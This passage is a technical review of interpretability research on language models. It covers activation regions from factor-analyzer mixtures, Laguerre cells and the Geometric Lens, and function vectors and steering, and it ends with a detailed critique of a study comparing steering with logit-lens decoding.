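Walker and colleagues derive their regions from the network's computation. The method in *From Directions to Regions* uses only the places where activations fall. It fits a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that describes each activation in two steps. The model first picks a region k with probability πₖ, and then generates the activation as

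x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's centre, which is a typical activation and is unrelated to the centroids of local maps. The matrix Wₖ has R columns, z contains R random numbers, and ε is independent noise in each coordinate. Each region is therefore a cloud around its centre, stretched along its own R directions.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that each region produced a given activation. The activation's two main parts are then the centre of its most probable region and its offset within that region. Since the clouds have different shapes, the border where two regions are equally probable is usually curved. Rotating the columns of Wₖ doesn't change the fit, so a single column need not have a meaning, and the natural unit is the whole R-dimensional subspace they span.

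The researchers trained 12 such mixtures on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each mixture had roughly 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and a rank R of 10, and was trained on 100 million activations. One region in Llama contained uses of the word "National". Moving an activation to the region's centre promoted words such as "Association" and "Museum". Within the region, one direction promoted "League" and "Hockey", and another promoted "Commission" and "Congress". Other regions were broader, such as one for film genres.

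A single theme often covered several regions. For each of 670 regions, a language model judged whether the three nearest regions had the same theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. This resembles the proposal that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes. A comparison with randomly chosen regions would show how much of this overlap is due to closeness.

But these regions are not groups of polytopes. Replacing every later layer of the model with random weights would leave the activations at this layer, and therefore the mixture, unchanged, but it would completely change the polytopes and the centroids of the local maps. A fitted region may contain many neuron boundaries or few, and the fitting process does not test whether a direction has the same effect throughout the region. The mixture also describes rare activations poorly, because it has to assign them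 to regions fitted to other activations.

With 32,000 regions, the mixtures had a lower reconstruction error than sparse autoencoders at two of the four layers and a higher one at the other two. The researchers also assessed how much of each decomposition made sense in context, weighting the parts by size. The interpretable share was 96% for the mixtures and 29% for the autoencoders, but the criteria differed. For the autoencoders, a language model compared existing descriptions with the context, while for the mixtures, people judged whether an activation's neighbours within its region shared a concept.

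### Do the regions help?

A benchmark for locating variables is a more direct test. A researcher selects the parts of an activation that seem to hold a variable, replaces them with the corresponding parts from another input, and checks whether the model's answers change as they should. Three of the four tasks concern a city's continent, country and language, and the fourth concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

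The table gives accuracy in per cent. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which all the activations vary most. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a supervised method that learns directions for a given variable.

| Model | Variable | Sparse autoencoder | PCA | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 71.7 | 70.0 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 58.9 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
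| | Country | 56.1 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 64.9 | 77.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 70.6 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 56.8 | 57.0 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 57.6 | 54.0 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| | Answer position | 65.6 | 74.3 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat the sparse autoencoders on all eight tasks, but they had the advantage of being fitted to the benchmark's own training data, while the autoencoders were general-purpose. The researchers used small mixtures for this comparison, with 25 to 250 regions, rather than the large ones trained on general text.

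It is also doubtful that the regions caused the improvement. On the three city variables, a single factor analyzer, which has one centre and one set of directions for the whole space, did as well as the mixture. On answer position it reached only about 35% on both models, and the researchers conclude that complex variables need local regions. But the single analyzer had only as many directions as one region of the mixture. PCA also uses one set of directions for the whole space, and on answer position it came within three points of the mixture on Gemma and beat it on Llama. A global method with enough directions therefore seems competitive even on this task.

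The steering results support regions more strongly. To steer with a region, the researchers moved each activation part of the way to the centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

This is the same as adding α(μₖ − x), so the direction of the change depends on the starting activation. The models continued the words "I think that" at a range of steering strengths, for 250 randomly chosen regions or dictionary entries per layer. A language model then rated how strongly the text expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was. The mixtures' median score was roughly double that of sparse autoencoders on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at Llama's layer 8. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

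In a separate test on Gemma, the centres scored 0.24 on average when the researchers moved activations towards them, but 0.124 when they added the centres as fixed directions. Dictionary entries scored slightly higher when added (0.195) than when the researchers moved activations towards them (0.177). The centres thus seem to work as places in activation space and not as directions.

Part of this effect may arise because, with α = 0.5, the method removes half of the original activation, leaving less of the old content to compete with the new concept. The fluency scores fit this explanation. On Gemma, the mixtures scored 0.84 to 0.90 and the autoencoders 0.97 to 1.00, on a scale up to 2. Moving towards a random activation from the same region, or towards the average of all activations, would help to separate the effect of removing old content from that of adding the new concept.

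### One cell per token

Ma and Wolfinger start from the model's output. The unembedding gives token j the score Wⱼ·h + bⱼ, where h is the final activation. They define a concept as the set of final activations for which a given token has the highest score, and they call this set a Laguerre cell.

These cells form a power diagram, like the polytopes of a single ReLU layer. An activation belongs to the token for which

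‖h − cⱼ‖² − νⱼ

is smallest, with the centre cⱼ = Wⱼ/2 and the weight νⱼ = bⱼ + ‖Wⱼ‖²/4. Multiplying out the square leaves ‖h‖² minus the token's score. Because ‖h‖² is the same for every token, the smallest distance belongs to the highest score. The geometry is thus an exact restatement of how a model picks its most likely next token.

Each cell is convex and has flat sides, and a hyperplane separates any two of them. A category such as "pet" is a union of cells, and two such unions need not be separable by a hyperplane. Some tokens may have no cell, because without biases, a token whose vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors can never have the highest score.

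This definition makes concepts exact but limits them to the vocabulary. A property such as "this text is sarcastic" has no token of its own, and a word with two meanings has only one cell. Within a cell, every activation has the same top token, but the probabilities of all the tokens can still vary.

Ma and Wolfinger also try to read hierarchies, such as "animal" and "dog", from the weights. They define a domination score and argue that one token's cell contains another's when the score is positive. This claim contradicts their definition, in which cells do not overlap. For example, if two tokens in one dimension have scores 2h and h, the first wins when h is positive and the second wins when h is negative. Neither cell contains the other, but the domination score of the first over the second is positive. In their proof, they check only the centre of the second cell, which can lie outside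 the cell in a power diagram.

The score doesn't measure containment, but it may still correlate with hierarchy. With a baseline subtracted, it identified members of four categories with 59% to 88% accuracy on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, compared with about 51% for random sets. For animals on Gemma-2-2B, however, its accuracy was 57%, slightly below the 58% for random sets.

### The Geometric Lens

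Cells exist only at the end of the model, so Ma and Wolfinger need a way to extend them to earlier layers. They first consider a transformer with a single token. Because there is only one position to attend to, the attention weight is always 1 and attention becomes a linear map. If the MLPs use ReLUs and normalization is ignored, the whole model is piecewise affine, and the activation space of every layer divides into polytopes. Each activation is labeled by the final cell it leads to.

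When the input has more than one token, attention also brings in information from other positions. Ma and Wolfinger treat this as an extra displacement that can carry an activation into an area with a different label. To read an activation with their Geometric Lens, they remove all later displacements by running the residual stream at one position through the remaining layers while allowing that position to attend only to itself. They then report the top token. The method needs no training, and it works with smooth activation functions because it uses the model's own layers.

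Unlike the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers, the Geometric Lens runs them without context. Its output therefore shows what the model would predict if the position received nothing more from the rest of the text. The remaining MLPs may compute new information, so the activation may not have already contained the predicted token.

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the lens gave "Paris" without a leading space around layers 20 to 25 of Phi-2. It gave the correct form, with the space, only in the final layers. Ma and Wolfinger infer that the model first retrieves the fact and then works out the grammar. But the lens may have caused the missing space, because the later layers no longer had access to the preceding words.

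Ma and Wolfinger measured accuracy with prompts designed to mislead. In one, they told the model that Marseille and Lyon had swapped names in a fictional world, then asked for the city where the Louvre is located. The answer should still be Paris, but the models usually gave one of the two cities just mentioned. They used 100 such prompts for each of Paris, London and Berlin, and read the top token at layer 20 with three lenses, including Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a different prompt and lets the model continue. The figures below are averages over the three cities.

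| Model | Model's own answer | Logit lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.3% | 7% | 31% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 25% | 25% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 19% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 9% | 2% | 26% |

The Geometric Lens was the most accurate method for every model and city, apart from one tie with Patchscopes. It was still wrong more often than right for all four models, and for London on Gemma-2-9B it identified the right city only 6% of the time. The comparison left out the tuned lens because that lens requires training.

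Ma and Wolfinger conclude that the lens reveals the model's internal reasoning before the misleading names take over. But from layer 20 onwards, the lens also cuts the final position off from those names, which should make the right answer more likely even if the activation at layer 20 did not yet favour it. Running the model normally while blocking attention only to the two misleading names would help show how much of the improvement comes from removing the distraction. Ma and Wolfinger have not yet tested whether moving an activation into another cell steers the model.

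## Function vectors and why a direction can act without being readable

Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, tall: short, early:", a capable language model will usually continue with "late", although the prompt never mentions antonyms. This is in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. A function vector is a direction extracted from the model's activations on prompts like this one. Adding it to the activations for a prompt with no examples makes the model perform the task. With the antonym vector added, "early:" alone should lead to "late", and "hot:" to "cold".

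### Two ways to extract a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues build a function vector from the outputs of attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head computes its own weights and adds its own vector to the residual stream. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, has 448 heads.

1. Collect prompts that contain ten antonym pairs and a new word, and that the model completes correctly. Record what each head adds to the residual stream at the last token, and average this over the prompts.
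2. Shuffle the answers within each prompt, so that "hot" might come with "short" and the examples no longer demonstrate a task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the correct antonym rises. Repeat for every head.
4. Average these increases over many prompts and tasks, and keep the ten heads with the highest averages.
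5. Add up the step 1 averages of those ten heads. The sum is the antonym function vector.

Steps 2 to 4 are a form of causal mediation analysis, which tests whether a component carries the effect of a cause (here, the examples) to an outcome (the right answer). Every task uses the same ten heads, and only their average outputs differ. These heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. Adding outputs from different layers makes sense because all heads write to the same residual stream.

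*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends this procedure from worked examples to other prompts that specify a task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) replaces the search in steps 2 to 4 with a simpler ranking of heads by how much each head's output on the task prompts differs from its average over ordinary text.

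The other common method is the usual difference of averages for steering vectors, with the presence of examples as the contrast. If h is the residual stream at one layer and at the last token, then

v = (mean of h with examples) − (mean of h without examples)

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) uses 15 prompts of each kind and then adds αv to the residual stream, where α sets the strength. The subtraction removes only what the two sets of prompts share, so it keeps everything the examples change, including the length and layout of the prompt as well as the task. Selecting heads by their effect on the right answer should filter out some of this, but it takes many more runs of the model.

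### What the first experiments found

Todd and colleagues began with a cruder vector, the average residual stream at the last token of the antonym prompts. When they added it at layer 12 of GPT-J, the model gave the right antonym for 24.3% of new words without seeing any examples. Adding the function vector instead raised this to 48.2%. Over six tasks, the function vector raised accuracy on prompts with no examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only the words the model gets right with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

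The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'The word "x" means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found much the same thing by replacing an activation instead of adding to it. They gave the model examples followed by a dummy word and an arrow, and copied the activation at the arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on a new word and an arrow, without examples, and overwrote the activation at the arrow with the copy. The dummy word ensures that the copy cannot contain the answer for the new word. Over 18 tasks, including antonyms, this kept 80 to 90% of the models' accuracy with examples, compared with 10 to 20% with neither examples nor a vector.

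Hendel and colleagues also left the examples for one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Todd and colleagues then decoded the vectors with the unembedding. The antonym vector's top tokens were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but don't answer most antonym questions. The vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the vector for translating into French gave nonsense.

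To test whether these tokens account for the effect, the researchers built new vectors that gave the top 100 tokens nearly the same probabilities. With these vectors, accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. Accuracy on capitals fell less, from 83.2% to 58.1%, so the favoured tokens do seem to matter for that task.

Matching all 50,000 or so tokens brought the antonym vector back to 39.6%. This is expected from linear algebra, because the vector has 4,096 coordinates and 50,000 exact scores would normally determine it completely, apart from the length and average that normalization removes. A function vector is therefore unreadable only in the sense that its highest-scoring tokens do not reveal what it does. The full list of scores contains that information, but it is spread over thousands of unlikely tokens where nobody could make sense of it.

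### Why antonyms are a hard case

In the simplest account, a function vector works as an offset between words, like the step from "king" to "queen". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found vectors in GPT-2 Medium that work this way. When they prompted the model for the capital of Poland, the logit lens showed "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19, where an MLP had added a vector to the residual stream. They then ran the model on a meaningless prompt that repeated "table mug free China" and replaced the outputs of the last six MLPs with that vector. This could change the model's top prediction from "China" to "Beijing".

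Across all countries, the capital became the top prediction 21.3% of the time. A vector for capitalising words succeeded 53.5% of the time, and one for the past tense succeeded 7.8% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only in one-to-one relations.

No fixed offset can produce antonyms. If adding an offset to "hot" gives "cold" and adding the same offset to "cold" gives "hot", then adding it twice changes nothing, so it must be zero. Todd and colleagues conclude that the antonym vector must trigger a computation that depends on the word.

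The conclusion needs more support than this, because the model only has to rank the right word first. Suppose the unsteered model scores "the" 5, "cold" 3 and "hot" 1 after "hot:", and "the" 5, "hot" 3 and "cold" 1 after "cold:". A vector that adds 3 to the scores of "hot" and "cold" produces the right antonym both times. This works without the vector computing anything, because the unsteered model already scored the antonym higher than the word itself.

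Two other results count against the explanation that function vectors work by raising the scores of likely answers. If they did, a vector built to match only the antonym vector's top tokens should keep most of its effect, but it does not. Function vectors should also work when added just before the output, but they have almost no effect in the last layers. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so a vector of fixed length is smaller relative to it in those layers, but a drop to nearly zero suggests that later layers have to process the vector before it has an effect.

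### Reliability across models

Todd and Hendel each tested only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) repeated both methods on 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They divided each model's steered accuracy on a task by its accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of model–task pairs for which this ratio reached a given value.

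| Fraction of five-example accuracy | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, after search | Hendel's task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The search covered vector strengths from 0.5 to 64 and head counts from 2 to 1,024. All three columns use the best layer for each pair, which biases the results upward. Even so, about a quarter of the pairs never reached half the accuracy that five examples give.

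Todd and colleagues describe a small set of heads that carries the task, so the number of heads a vector needs bears on their theory as well as on practice. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. Translation out of English also needed more heads than other tasks. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and found nothing that explained which models could be steered.

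A function vector can also depend on how the examples were presented. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) extracted antonym vectors from French prompts and from multiple-choice questions, then used them on open-ended English prompts. The function vectors often lost their effect, especially those from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors, an alternative type, had a weaker effect on the original format but kept their effect more consistently on others. So the direction that triggers a task probably varies with language and format, even within one model.

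### Instructions and answers

Adding a direction for the answer "Paris" favours "Paris" after every country, whereas a direction that amounts to the instruction "give the capital" should lead to "Paris" after "France" and "Tokyo" after "Japan". Nadaf describes function vectors as "computational instructions" and reports some that steer with over 90% accuracy even though their top tokens are incoherent.

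A function vector is unlikely to contain a particular answer because it is extracted by averaging over prompts with many different answers, such as "late", "cold" and "small". No single answer should stand out in the average, and the prompts may not have included the answer to a new question. At most, the average can favour a type of word, as the vector for capitals does. This would explain why one cannot find "late" in the antonym vector.

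Whether "late" appears in the activations is a separate matter, and it requires a different calculation. If U is the unembedding and Norm is the final normalization, the two readings are

reading the vector: U·Norm(v)

reading an activation: U·Norm(h + αv)

With α = 0, the second formula is the ordinary logit lens, which shows how close the model was to the answer without steering. With a larger α, the formula shows the immediate effect of steering when applied at the layer where the vector is added, and the effect after further processing when applied to a later layer's activations.

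When αv is added to h at a layer, normalization divides both by the same number, so each token's score is the sum of a part from h and a part from v. If v has no sensible reading, adding it cannot change the readout at that layer in a sensible way, so any useful effect has to come from later layers.

### Steering across a boundary

A network with two coordinates and one neuron is enough to show how this can happen. Let the answer token's reading direction be u = (0, 1), so that the readout of an activation h = (h₁, h₂) is just h₂. Let the steering vector be v = (1, 0). A later block adds

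(0, 3)·ReLU(h₁ − 1)

to the residual stream. The neuron in this block has its boundary at h₁ = 1.

At h = (0.5, 0), the readout is 0, the neuron is off, and the block adds nothing. Adding v gives (1.5, 0). The readout is still 0 because u·v = 0, but the neuron is now on and outputs 0.5. The block adds (0, 1.5), and the readout becomes 1.5. Other strengths give the following results.

| Strength α | h₁ | Readout before the block | Readout after the block |
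|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

Up to half of v, steering does nothing. Beyond that, the readout grows by 3 for each further unit of v.

The Jacobian at the starting point predicts that moving along v has no effect at any strength, because the neuron is off there and the final readout changes at a rate of (0, 1) with respect to (h₁, h₂). Once the neuron is on, the rate is (3, 1), and the predicted effect is 3 per unit. Half of v lies on each side of the boundary, so its true effect is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The Jacobian describes the map inside one polytope, and here steering works by moving the activation into another.

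A vector can be unreadable without crossing any boundary. Starting from (1.5, 0), where the neuron is already on, adding v leaves the readout before the block at 0 and raises the readout after the block from 1.5 to 4.5. The Jacobian predicts this effect exactly, and a readout that uses the Jacobian would detect v. So a direction that has an effect but doesn't decode to sensible tokens is not evidence of a boundary crossing. It would be better evidence if adding the direction did nothing below some strength and the Jacobian failed to predict the effect above that strength.

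The contrast is less stark with a smooth activation function. If we replace the ReLU with Swish, adding v still raises the final readout by 1.5, but the Jacobian at the starting point now predicts a rise of 0.78, and adding half of v already raises the readout by 0.57. In such a model, we should expect the Jacobian to predict some of the effect but underestimate it.

The example has only one possible answer, so v might as well be an answer direction. To get an instruction, the neurons must also depend on the word in the prompt. Suppose attention has brought that word to the last position, and t is the strength of the antonym vector:

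ReLU(hot + t − 1.5) adds to the score of "cold"

ReLU(cold + t − 1.5) adds to the score of "hot"

Here "hot" and "cold" are 1 if the word is in the prompt and 0 otherwise. With t = 0, both neurons are off. With t = 1, the first switches on only after "hot" and the second only after "cold". The same vector moves the two activations into different polytopes, so it turns each word into the other, which no fixed offset could do. With t = 2, both neurons are on whatever the word is, so the wrong answers also start to rise. This would explain why a function vector can fail when it is too strong as well as when it is too weak.

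It is an open question whether real function vectors work like this. They could also change the attention weights so that the last position draws more on the word in the prompt, which would not involve a polytope boundary.

### Reading directions and steering directions

In the example, a block of the network lies between the steering vector and the readout. At the last layer nothing lies between them, and there Park and colleagues can say exactly how reading and steering are related. For a concept W, such as male to female, let γ_W be their reading direction, taken from output words, and λ_W their steering direction, taken from contexts. For every concept Z that can vary independently of W, such as lower to upper case, they prove that

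λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0

So steering towards "queen" raises its score relative to "king", but leaves "King" where it was relative to "king".

In two dimensions, suppose γ_W = (1, 0) and γ_Z = (1, 1). Steering with γ_W would also change Z, because γ_W and γ_Z have a dot product of 1. The vector λ_W = (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with γ_W and 0 with γ_Z, so it changes only W. Likewise, λ_Z = (0, 1) changes only Z.

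An inner product is a rule for calculating lengths and angles, and replacing the dot product a·b with aᵀMb, for a suitable matrix M, gives a new one. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes the reading directions of independent concepts perpendicular, so γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0. Under certain conditions, M then converts each reading direction into the matching steering direction:

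λ_W = Mγ_W

In the example, M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). It turns (1, 0) into (1, −1) and (1, 1) into (0, 1), as required.

To estimate M in a real model, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept says little about its value for an independent one. Learning that a word is French, for instance, should not reveal whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

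M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. The assumption actually allows a whole family of matrices. Park and colleagues choose the simplest and say they have no principle for preferring it.

They tested this choice on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. Most unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular, but this is weak evidence here too, since *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports right angles almost everywhere. The steering test is more convincing. Adding increasing multiples of the male-to-female vector on the prompt "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five, without changing the score of "King" relative to "king".

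The condition λ_W·γ_W > 0 means that, at the last layer, any vector that steers a concept must also register along that concept's reading direction. The steering and reading directions can differ widely, but they cannot be perpendicular, as u and v are in the one-neuron example. Separate directions therefore cannot fully explain how a function vector acts without being readable, and the explanation must also include computation in later layers.

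Even at the last layer, one steering direction may not suit every activation. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, point out that constant score differences do not guarantee constant probabilities. If "king" and "King" both become ten times less likely, their relative scores are unchanged, but the probability has gone to other words. Their remedy, dual steering, moves the activation in small steps Δh, each of which solves

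Cov(γ | h)·Δh = εβ

where β is a linear probe for the concept and ε is a small number. The covariance now weights each token by its current probability, so the direction of the step depends on h. On Gemma-3-4B, this changed the intended concept with less disturbance to other words than adding β directly. In the terms used for polytopes, the steering direction is only locally aligned, although no neuron switches on or off.

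Neither paper settles whether its results hold in the middle layers, where several of the assumptions could fail. The proofs assume that scores are linear in the activation, which is false when MLPs and attention follow. The covariance matrix is computed from the unembedding, so using it at layer 10 assumes that layer 10 represents information in the same coordinates as the last layer. Converting reading directions into steering directions also requires as many independent concepts as there are dimensions, which is 4,096 in LLaMA-2.

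The most serious problem for function vectors is the definition of a concept. Park and colleagues assume that one can tell a concept's value from the output word. For example, "queen" is female and "king" is male. This does not hold for tasks. "Small" is the right answer to both "antonym of big" and "synonym of little", so one cannot tell from the output alone which task the model performed. The theory therefore provides no reading direction for "give the antonym".

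## Experiments on steering without decoding

Nadaf used the logit lens to look for a task's answers in a model's activations, and compared the results with how well function vectors steered the model. Steering worked on some tasks where the lens found nothing at any layer. This was more common than the reverse, in which the lens found the answer but steering failed. Nadaf had expected some cases of the reverse, but they were rare. The starting hypothesis was that steering fails when the model lacks the information for a task, so the lens should fail on the same tasks.

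### Twelve tasks in six models

The study covers Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Its 12 tasks include antonyms, capitals, plurals, past tenses, translation into Spanish, the colours of objects, spelling a word backwards and reversing the sentiment of a phrase. Each task has eight templates, such as "The capital of {X} is", "capital({X}) =" and "What is the capital of {X}?".

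For each template, Nadaf extracted vectors as a difference of averages and added them to 50 prompts without examples, at strengths from 0.5 to 5. The reported accuracy is for the best layer and strength. An answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the text the model generates, which is limited to five tokens for most tasks.

Averaged over templates, accuracy ranged from 0.845 to 1.000 for plurals and from 0.823 to 0.982 for past tenses, depending on the model. It ranged from 0.028 to 0.393 for spelling words backwards and from 0.045 to 0.198 for reversing sentiment. Steering worked best on the tasks that a model already did fairly well without examples.

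Nadaf then tested each vector on the other templates for the same task. Eight templates give 56 ordered pairs per task, or 672 per model and 4,032 in all. Most vectors transferred well. On the base Llama model, antonym vectors scored 0.738 on their own template and 0.744 on others, though translation vectors fell from 0.833 to 0.656. Vectors that worked poorly on their own template usually worked poorly on others. The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors barely predicted transfer, explaining at most 1.1% more of the variation once the task was known.

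These results show that the vectors do not depend on the exact wording of a prompt, but every template contains a word that names the task, such as "capital" or "antonym". The model therefore doesn't need the vector to identify the task. The vector might mainly make it reply at once with a short answer, which prompts with examples also demonstrate. Each of the 4,032 pairs stays within a single task, so they cannot rule this out. Adding the plural vector to prompts about capitals could test it.

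### The 72 cells

The comparison with the logit lens uses far fewer cases, one for each of the 12 tasks in each of the six models. Nadaf calls a task decodable if, at some layer, the lens ranks the first token of the correct answer among its top ten for more than 10% of inputs. A task is steerable if steering accuracy exceeds 10%.

| Model | Both | Steerable only | Decodable only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
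| Gemma, base | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, base | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral, base | 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 58 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

In most cells, steering and the lens both succeed. The ten "steerable only" cells are the evidence for steering without decoding. Nadaf treats capitals on the base Llama model as the clearest case. With a vector added at layer 4, the model named countries' capitals with an accuracy of 0.880, but the lens score never rose above 0.056.

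Nadaf also applied the unembedding to the vectors themselves. The past-tense vector worked on more than 80% of prompts in every model, yet its top tokens on the base Llama model included "deo", "aber" and "aday". On average, fewer than 4% of a vector's top 50 tokens in every model were correct answers to any question in the task. The first-letter task was a partial exception because its vector favoured single characters, but not the right ones for a particular word.

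Nadaf takes the meaningless tokens as the strongest evidence that function vectors are instructions. But the logit lens gives poor readings of almost everything in early layers, so a vector for the answer "Paris" might also produce nonsense at layer 4. Without such a vector for comparison, we cannot tell from the projections whether a function vector is an instruction or an answer stored in a different format.

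### What counts as steerable

The definition of "steerable" is generous. The paper says that accuracy is averaged over the eight templates, but the counts in the table match accuracy on the best template. Using the averages, 53 cells are both steerable and decodable, 9 are steerable only, 8 are decodable only and 2 are neither. For capitals on Llama, the average is 0.665, not 0.880. The lens scores also seem to come from the best template, since every score for capitals is a multiple of 1/90 and the task has 90 countries.

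A task can count as steerable even when steering does nothing. In 42 of the 72 cells, the model already scored above 0.10 on average without a vector. Some of the gains are also luck, because steering accuracy is the best result over many layers and strengths, measured on the same 50 prompts. On the base Llama model, naming a word's category counts as steerable because one template reached 0.40, although the other seven scored between 0.00 and 0.14.

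Nadaf reports that steering almost never reduced average accuracy below the unsteered level. Choosing the best setting makes this result likely, because a vector that does harm at most strengths will still appear harmless if it does no harm at one of them.

### Reading a run without the vector

Nadaf measured the lens scores in the table on runs without an added vector, so the comparison is between a steered model's answers and an unsteered model's activations.

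Without steering, the base Llama model named the right capital for 8% of countries, compared with 84% when the prompt included five examples. A lens score of 0.056 is about what we should expect from a model that won't name the capital. Most of the gap between the lens scores of 0.880 and 0.056 therefore comes from a difference in what the two runs compute, rather than from an answer that was present but that the lens failed to detect.

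The same explanation covers seven of the ten "steerable only" cells: three for colours, two for capitals, one for categories and one for synonyms. In all seven, the unsteered model's accuracy was between 0.02 and 0.09. These cells support the idea that the vector starts a computation that would not otherwise happen, but they do not show that the computation cannot be decoded while it happens.

The other three cells are for naming a word's first letter, and they have a different problem.

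### Two ways of scoring an answer

Steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the generated text, whereas the lens has to find one particular token at the end of the prompt. If a model replies to a question about France with a quotation mark followed by "Paris", steering counts as successful even though the lens may miss the answer.

We can check whether this matters at the last layer, where the logit lens is the model's own output. Nadaf always generated the highest-scoring token, so the first token of each reply is the one the lens ranks first at that layer. The share of replies that begin with the expected token therefore cannot exceed the lens score there.

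For first letters, the two measures disagree even on unsteered runs. The base Llama model answered 17% of these questions correctly in its generated text, but its lens score was 0.000 at every layer, so none of its replies began with the expected token. The instruction-tuned Gemma model answered 41% correctly, with a lens score of at most 0.081. Hidden information cannot explain this disagreement, because the information is in the output.

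The cause may be a token mismatch. According to an appendix, the lens looks for the answer "A" as a token without a leading space, but after a phrase such as "The first letter of apple is" a model would normally produce the separate token that includes the space. The score for generated text is probably also too lenient. Nadaf marks only the capitalisation task as case-sensitive, so elsewhere "a" presumably counts as "A". Any reply that contains the letter within three tokens would then be correct, even if it just repeats the word. The instruction-tuned Gemma model scored 0.41 with no examples and 0.15 with five, which makes little sense if the score measures ability.

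The study's largest gap between steering (0.960) and the lens (0.047) is for first letters on the instruction-tuned Llama model. This gap is therefore poor evidence that steering bypasses the unembedding. Translation has a milder version of the same problem. The instruction-tuned Gemma model translated 62% of words correctly without steering, but the expected token was in the lens's top ten for at most 31%.

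Nadaf also ran the lens on steered activations, which is a better test. On the base Llama model, the highest score for capitals after steering was 0.078 across all templates and all layers after the steered one. Nadaf concludes that the vector acts through a channel the lens does not detect, such as a change in attention. That could explain low scores in the middle layers but not at the last layer, because the model chooses its next token from the last layer's scores, so any effect on that choice must appear there.

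If those runs used the same strength as the runs that reached 0.880, most of the correct replies must have begun with some other token. The paper does not give the strength for the lens readings, so a weaker vector might explain the result instead. A mismatch in scoring is likely for capitals and certain for first letters. To settle the question for capitals, one would read the steered run at the position just before the answer, using the same strength and the token the model actually produced.

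### Ten cells or fourteen

When Nadaf adds a second readout, the number of steerable cells that the logit lens cannot decode rises from 10 to 14. Cells that are both steerable and decodable fall from 58 to 54, those only decodable fall from 3 to 2, and those that are neither rise from 1 to 2. The paper does not explain the change, but a different way of scoring the sentiment task would account for it.

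In the first count, the lens only had to distinguish positive answers from negative ones. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a threshold of 0.10 is almost no test. If the lens has to identify the answer's first token, as in the other tasks, most of the sentiment cells should fail. Five of the six models are steerable on this task. Moving four of them from "both" to "steerable only", and the sixth model from "decodable only" to "neither", gives exactly the second set of numbers.

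This also removes one of the three cells that seemed to show decoding without steering. The lens score for sentiment on the base Mistral model was 0.417, which is worse than guessing. The other two cells are for spelling words backwards on the Mistral models. The lens was scored on the first token of the reversed word, which it decoded for 13.8% of inputs, while the steered model had to produce the whole word and did so for at most 8%. So the difference in scoring can favour the lens as well as steering.

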